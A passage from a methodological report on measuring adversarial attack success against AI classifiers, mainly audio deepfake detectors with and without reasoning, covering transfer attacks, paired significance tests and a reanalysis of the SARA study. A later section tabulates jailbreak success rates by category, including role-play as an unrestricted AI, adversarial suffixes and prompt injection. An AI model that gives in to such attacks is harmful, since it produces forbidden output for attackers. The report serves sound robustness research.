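In the example, the restriction also drops the 300 hard inputs that only A labels correctly, which account for A's whole advantage. The shared inputs are no harder than the weaker model can label correctly, so equal rates on them don't show that the models are equally robust on harder inputs.

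When many models are compared, the set of inputs they all label correctly can become very small. If ten models each label 90% of inputs correctly and their errors are independent, all ten are right on only 35%. Adding an eleventh model would also change the inputs used to calculate every other model's rate. Comparing two models at a time avoids both problems, but the results for different pairs then cover different inputs.

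A study can keep the discarded information by reporting results separately for three groups: inputs labeled correctly by both models, by A only, and by B only. In the example, the attack reverses 10% of each model's verdicts in the first group and 50% of A's verdicts in the second. The third group is empty.

### Attacks built for each model and attacks built on another

Chouldechova and colleagues define a direct attack as one developed on the same model it targets. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a different model, the source, and then uses it on the target. The table gives invented success rates for two detectors.

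| Attack built on | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 50% |

Direct attacks succeed less often against A (40%) than against B (50%), so A is the better choice if attackers can query the detector freely. If they have to develop their attacks on another model, B is better, because transfer attacks succeed against it 10% of the time, compared with 30% for A. A researcher who builds one set of attacks on A and tries it on both detectors gets success rates of 40% against A and 10% against B. Because this compares a direct attack with a transfer attack, it makes B look far more robust than it is against attackers who can query it.

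The result of a direct attack depends on the search method as well as the model. If the detector's score is nearly always close to 0 or 100%, it provides little guidance for a search that relies on it. The detector may therefore resist the search but still fail on a rewording that the attacker found using another model. Transfer attacks can reveal this weakness.

The success rate of transferred attacks depends on the source, the model they were built on. *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) transferred attacks in both directions between two image classifiers and found that success in one direction did not predict success in the other. A study of transfer therefore needs several sources, with a separate rate for each pair of source and target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026)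 reports results this way, and calculates each rate over the fake images that the target labelled correctly before the attack. It also considers an attacker who can't obtain a source with the target's exact backbone, the pretrained network on which a detector is built. This restriction would matter for a test of reasoning, because the label-only and reasoning versions of one audio model share a backbone, and attacks might transfer between them unusually well.

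The form in which an attack reaches the target also matters. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) notes that attackers often deliver transfer attacks as saved images, which allow only certain pixel values. For audio, researchers should likewise save the altered recording in an ordinary format and reload it before giving it to the target.

Fixed corruptions such as added noise need no source model. Researchers can give every detector the same altered files, as long as they draw the random settings once instead of redrawing them for each detector.

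### Intervals for one rate and for a difference

A 95% confidence interval shows how far a rate could be from its true value because of the particular inputs in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for results that are either right or wrong, which for an ASR becomes:

ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / n)

Here n is the number of originally correct verdicts, not the number of inputs. An ASR of 25% on 800 correct verdicts has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For five successes in five attempts, it gives a margin of zero, so such cases need an exact interval.

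Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a table without margins of error can mislead. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by 3.1 on a programming test and 2.7 on a multilingual one, so Dreadnought seems to win two out of three. But the confidence intervals for Galleon's two deficits, −7.2 to +1.0 and −6.1 to +0.7, both include zero. Only Galleon's lead in mathematics, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8, is clearly more than chance.

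When two models judge the same inputs, the best test compares them input by input. Suppose detectors A and B both label the same 1,000 clean recordings correctly, and an attack gives these results:

| | B stays right | B turns wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stays right | 650 | 90 |
| A turns wrong | 60 | 200 |

The ASR is 26% for A and 29% for B. McNemar's test ignores the 850 recordings on which the detectors did equally well or badly, and uses only the 150 on which exactly one of them failed. If the detectors were equally robust, each would be as likely as the other to be the one that failed, so A and B should each account for about 75. The test statistic is:

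z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.45

This gives p = 0.014, so a split this uneven would be rare if the detectors were equally robust. The difference is 3 points, plus or minus about 2.4. A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as separate samples would give p = 0.13 and would not detect the difference.

McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice can matter in small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. Seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The formula above gives p = 0.034, but the exact test, which adds up probabilities of coin tosses, gives p = 0.070. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact two-sided p-value and gives 0.039. The researchers calculated each test's false positive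 rate in 9,595 scenarios without a true difference, with a target of 5%. The exact test was too cautious, averaging about 2%, while the mid-p test never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p test and advise against the exact one. For the two detectors, the exact test gives 0.018 and the mid-p test 0.014.

McNemar's test can compare two models' ASRs on the inputs both models classify correctly before the attack, or their accuracies under attack on the whole test set. It can't compare ASRs that cover different inputs, such as the 23.3% and 10% in the ranking example. For those, researchers can use a bootstrap, which draws inputs at random from the test set with replacement, recalculates both rates, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies.

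### Recordings that are not independent

McNemar's test treats every recording as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 1,000 recordings are really 250 sentences, each in four voices. If a particular rewording fools detector B in one voice, it will probably fool B in others too, so the test set contains less information than its size suggests. The variance of the difference grows by a factor of:

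1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of recordings per sentence and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 4 and r = 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The z value falls from 2.45 to 1.55 and p rises to 0.12, so the apparent difference between A and B could easily be due to chance.

Corrections of this size occur with real models. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, after grouping the questions by passage, and 0.44 without grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. In a test of rewording attacks, the bootstrap should likewise resample whole source sentences, each with every voice and rewording.

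Voices are a harder problem because there are so few of them. In SARA, the ASR of Phi-4-multimodal with reasons was 94.7%, 55.8%, 39.5% and 20.5% in the four Kokoro voices. If these voices were a random sample of all synthetic voices, the mean of 52.6% would have a margin of error of about 50 percentage points either way. More recordings in the same four voices would hardly reduce that margin.

### Repeated runs and many comparisons

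A reasoning classifier can give different verdicts on the same input, so part of the error in its score comes from random variation between runs. Miller shows that averaging K runs per input divides this part of the variance by K but does not reduce the variation between inputs. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across inputs, two runs per input cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs, adding new inputs therefore reduces the error more than repeating old ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging repeated runs on 164 programming tasks lowers the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

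Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. In Miller's example, a temperature of zero removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between inputs, because it turns every chance of success above 50% into a certain success and every chance below 50% into a certain failure.

Comparing reasoning classifiers with label-only ones requires care because their probabilities have to be measured differently. A label-only model has a definite probability for each label, which researchers can read without sampling. A reasoning classifier writes a trace first, and its label probabilities depend on that trace, so researchers have to run it repeatedly to measure its average behaviour. If the attack uses a search, each run must repeat the search too.

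Rerunning one trained model doesn't capture differences between training runs or between prompts. To claim that a training method makes detectors more robust, researchers need several detectors trained with different random seeds, each counting as one observation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured a similar problem for language models as judges. Standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt were 53% to 70% too small. More data made the confidence intervals less trustworthy, because a larger sample narrows the interval but can't correct the error from using one particular judge or prompt.

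Studies with many models and attacks will also find some differences by chance. Comparing two modes of five models under seven attacks takes 35 tests. If there were no true differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 83%. Holm's method controls this risk by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05 / 35 (about 0.0014), the next with 0.05 / 34, and so on until one is above its threshold. The result for detectors A and B, p = 0.014, would not pass if it were the smallest of 35. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that combines paired tests, clustering and corrections for many comparisons, and says that all its methods are decades old.

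### Does reasoning make a detector more robust?

The two versions of SARA answer this question differently. In the first, Nguyen and Le reported that reasoning was a "shield" for Qwen2-Audio and Granite 3.3, whose ASRs fell (p = 0.0027), and a "tax" on Phi-4 and Gemma 3n, whose ASRs rose. Phi-4's rose by 21.4 points, but the rise for Gemma 3n was not statistically significant. In the revision, Nguyen and colleagues added Audio Flamingo 3, separated the attack families, and found that reasoning raised ASR under acoustic attacks (p = 0.0003) but made no significant difference under rewording (p = 0.27).

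The revision's text describes the rewording result as both a rise and a fall. Its table shows a fall, from 71.75% to 61.73% on average. The next table gives the averages for each model, calculated for this report from the study's results.

| Model | Acoustic, label only | Acoustic, reasons first | Rewording, label only | Rewording, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 36.6% | 45.7% | 82.8% | 31.5% |
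| Granite 3.3 | 34.4% | 49.7% | 94.3% | 51.8% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 40.7% | 46.1% | 31.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3n | 30.6% | 49.1% | 54.9% | 82.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.6% | 46.2% | 95.6% | 90.0% |

Much of the conflict between the versions disappears when the attack families are separated. The first version's figures for the shield and the tax match the results for rewording attacks only. Under those attacks, Phi-4's ASR rose by an average of 21.5 points across the four voices, and a paired t-test on the eight results for Qwen2-Audio and Granite gives exactly p = 0.0027. The test named in the paper is Welch's t-test, which ignores the pairing and would give about 0.0007. Under acoustic attacks, reasoning raised Qwen2-Audio's ASR by 9 points and Granite's by 15, so it shielded neither model.

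Another problem with the first version's groups is that Nguyen and Le put two models together because their ASRs had fallen, and then tested whether the group's ASR had fallen. Even if reasoning had no effect, about half of the models would show a fall by chance, and a group of those models would always have a lower average. A better test is whether the effect of reasoning varies more between the four models than the differences between voices would explain. An analysis of variance on the 16 rewording results gives p of about 0.002, so the models probably respond differently. But with only two models in each group, the data can't support the paper's explanation that good acoustic perception produces the shield.

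With reasoning, ASR under rewording changed by −51 points for Qwen2-Audio, −43 for Granite, −6 for Audio Flamingo 3, +21 for Phi-4 and +28 for Gemma. The large increases and decreases mostly cancel out in the average, so the revision's p = 0.27 doesn't mean that reasoning has no effect under rewording.

The revision's p-values also depend on what counts as an observation. Paired t-tests reproduce both if they treat each combination of model and recipe (15 in all) or model and voice (20) as independent. But all results for one model depend on the same training, and those for acoustic attacks also share the same clean recordings. The table shows the results with each model counted as one observation.

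| Attack family | Mean change in ASR with reasons | p, every combination | p, one average per model | 95% interval, one average per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | +13.8 points | 0.0003 | 0.0085 | +6 to +22 |
| Rewording | −10.0 points | 0.27 | 0.57 | −55 to +35 |

The acoustic result still holds, since ASR rose for all five models, but the clean recordings were not rerun, so some of the rise may be ordinary variation in the longer outputs. The interval for rewording is so wide that the average effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. To claim that reasoning makes no difference, the researchers would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval lies within a margin they set in advance, such as 5 points either way.

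### The SARA comparison on shared recordings

The label-only and reasoning modes were often right on different recordings, so comparing their ASRs can be misleading, as with models A and B. SARA doesn't report results for the recordings that both modes labelled correctly, but a reader can sometimes calculate limits on the ASRs for them. If the two modes label shares OC₁ and OC₂ of the clean recordings correctly, both are right on at least OC₁ + OC₂ − 1 of them. When this share is large, the ASRs on the shared recordings can't differ much from the published ones.

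For the British male voice, all four models in the detailed tables were reasonably accurate in both modes. The ranges below were calculated for this report, on the assumption that both modes judged the same clean recordings.

| Model | Recordings right in both modes, at least | ASR on these, label only | ASR on these, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 86% | 82–83% | 7–23% |
| Granite 3.3 | 73% | 84–87% | 12–47% |
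| Phi-4-multimodal | 99% | 17–18% | 20–21% |
| Gemma 3n | 89% | 0–2% | 67% |

In this voice, reasoning protected Qwen2-Audio and Granite but greatly harmed Gemma, and different starting recordings can't explain any of these effects. Granite's results with and without reasoning can't be compared for the American female voice, because the label-only mode was right on only 0.5% of the recordings. Yet the fall in its attack success rate there, from 100% to 40.7%, counts as much toward the model's average as the much better supported fall in the British male voice.

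The attack may still account for part of the differences, because its search chose new sentences for each mode. Testing each mode on the sentences that fooled the other would show how much of Gemma's weakness is specific to the search.

### Reasoning models under other attacks

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) found a similar mixture of gains and losses in general-purpose chat models. The study used 35 kinds of prompt to try to make six models produce forbidden output. Three were reasoning models, and the other three were their non-reasoning counterparts from the same families. The average ASR was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others.

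| Attack category | Kinds of prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks (an automated search for prompts) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play as an unrestricted AI | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

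The 3-point advantage depends on the mix of attacks. If the seven categories are weighted equally, the averages are 45.1% with reasoning and 44.4% without, and the order reverses (calculated here). The right weights depend on which attacks a system will face.

The study reports no significance tests. In the three families, ASR changed by −4.2 points (DeepSeek), +0.3 (Qwen) and −5.1 (Llama), and a paired test on these changes gives p = 0.21. Some category results also come from few outputs. The rates for the tree of attacks are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 outputs per model. DeepSeek's rise in this category from 3.7% to 81.5% is too large to be chance, but Llama's fall from 48.1% to 25.9% could well be chance.

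The pairs differ in more than reasoning. The Qwen comparison is between a reasoning model and a model specialised for programming, and the Llama comparison is between Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter model and Meta's 70-billion-parameter original. An automatic judge also decided which outputs counted as successes, and reasoning models usually write longer outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured ASR falls as outputs get longer, possibly because the judge makes different errors on long texts. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model. SARA's design is better on both points, because it compares two modes of the same model and a program can read the verdict directly.

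### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

The ASR for fake recordings also depends on how readily a detector labels recordings as fake. Comparing detectors fairly therefore requires setting their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on clean genuine recordings.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, show how much the choice of threshold can change a comparison, although they did not attack the inputs. They tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe, or that check whether an answer contains invented claims. At the default threshold, reasoning generally improved accuracy. One fine-tuned safety classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold tightened to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts, while the same model without reasoning caught 40.0%.

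On a platform with 100 unsafe posts among 10,000, the default threshold would catch 77 of the unsafe posts and raise about 1,515 false alarms. At the strict threshold, each version would raise 99 false alarms, but the reasoning version would catch only 14 unsafe posts, while the version without reasoning would catch 40.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the model writes its reasoning, the probability it assigns to one label usually moves towards 100%, even when that label is wrong. In one example, the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the trace. Wrong verdicts then have scores as extreme as right ones, so no threshold can separate them. The extreme scores might also give a search attack less information to guide it, which would lower a reasoning model's ASR under direct attacks without making the model more robust.

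The result has exceptions. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, the model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of invented claims with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at 1% false positives. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. The effect of reasoning also depends on how the score is obtained. On the safety tests, QwQ-32B did worse with reasoning (16.8% against 30.6%) when the score was the probability of the label, but better (15.5% against 10.0%) when the model stated its confidence as a number.

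SARA compares modes only by their default verdicts. When they gave reasons, Granite and Gemma had more trouble with genuine speech, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a strong bias towards false positives. Some of Granite's protection against rewording may therefore come from answering "fake" more often. Gemma became much easier to fool despite the same bias, so the bias can't explain both models' results. Measuring ASR at a fixed false-positive rate, with the threshold set before the attack, would separate this bias from robustness.

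### What a study should report

The table lists what a study needs to support each claim. Every claim also requires the attempt budget and the number of outputs without a verdict. The statistical test should group recordings that share a source text, voice or training run, and a study that makes many comparisons should correct for their number.

| Claim | Counts to publish | Controls | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
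| The attack reverses verdicts | The four transitions between right and wrong, for each class | Rerun of the clean inputs with as many queries | Paired difference between attack and rerun |
| Model A keeps more of its correct verdicts than B | Inputs that both, only A and only B label correctly, with reversals in each group | Same attack and budget, and the same false-positive rate | McNemar's mid-p test on shared inputs |
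| Model A is more accurate under attack | Right and wrong verdicts of both models on every attacked input | Same inputs, and clean accuracy beside the result | McNemar's mid-p test on all inputs |
| Reasoning makes models more robust | Shared-input results for each model in both modes | Same base model and training data, several training seeds | Paired test with one average per model, and a test of whether the effect differs between models |
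| Reasoning makes no difference | As above | As above, with the largest negligible difference set in advance | Equivalence test |
| One attack family is stronger | Recordings that each family reverses alone, and that both reverse | Same clean recordings, comparable search and limits on quality | McNemar's mid-p test at each budget |
| Attacks transfer between models | A success rate for each source and target | Random changes of the same size, with source and target kept separate | Bootstrap over source inputs |
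| The attack weakens coherence | Stance by verdict, for each class, before and after | Judge's error rates for each model and attack, and agreement by chance | Paired change, with the judge's error in the interval |
| Contradictions warn of wrong verdicts | Contradictions on right and on wrong verdicts | Share of attacked inputs expected in use | Interval for the share of warnings that are correct |
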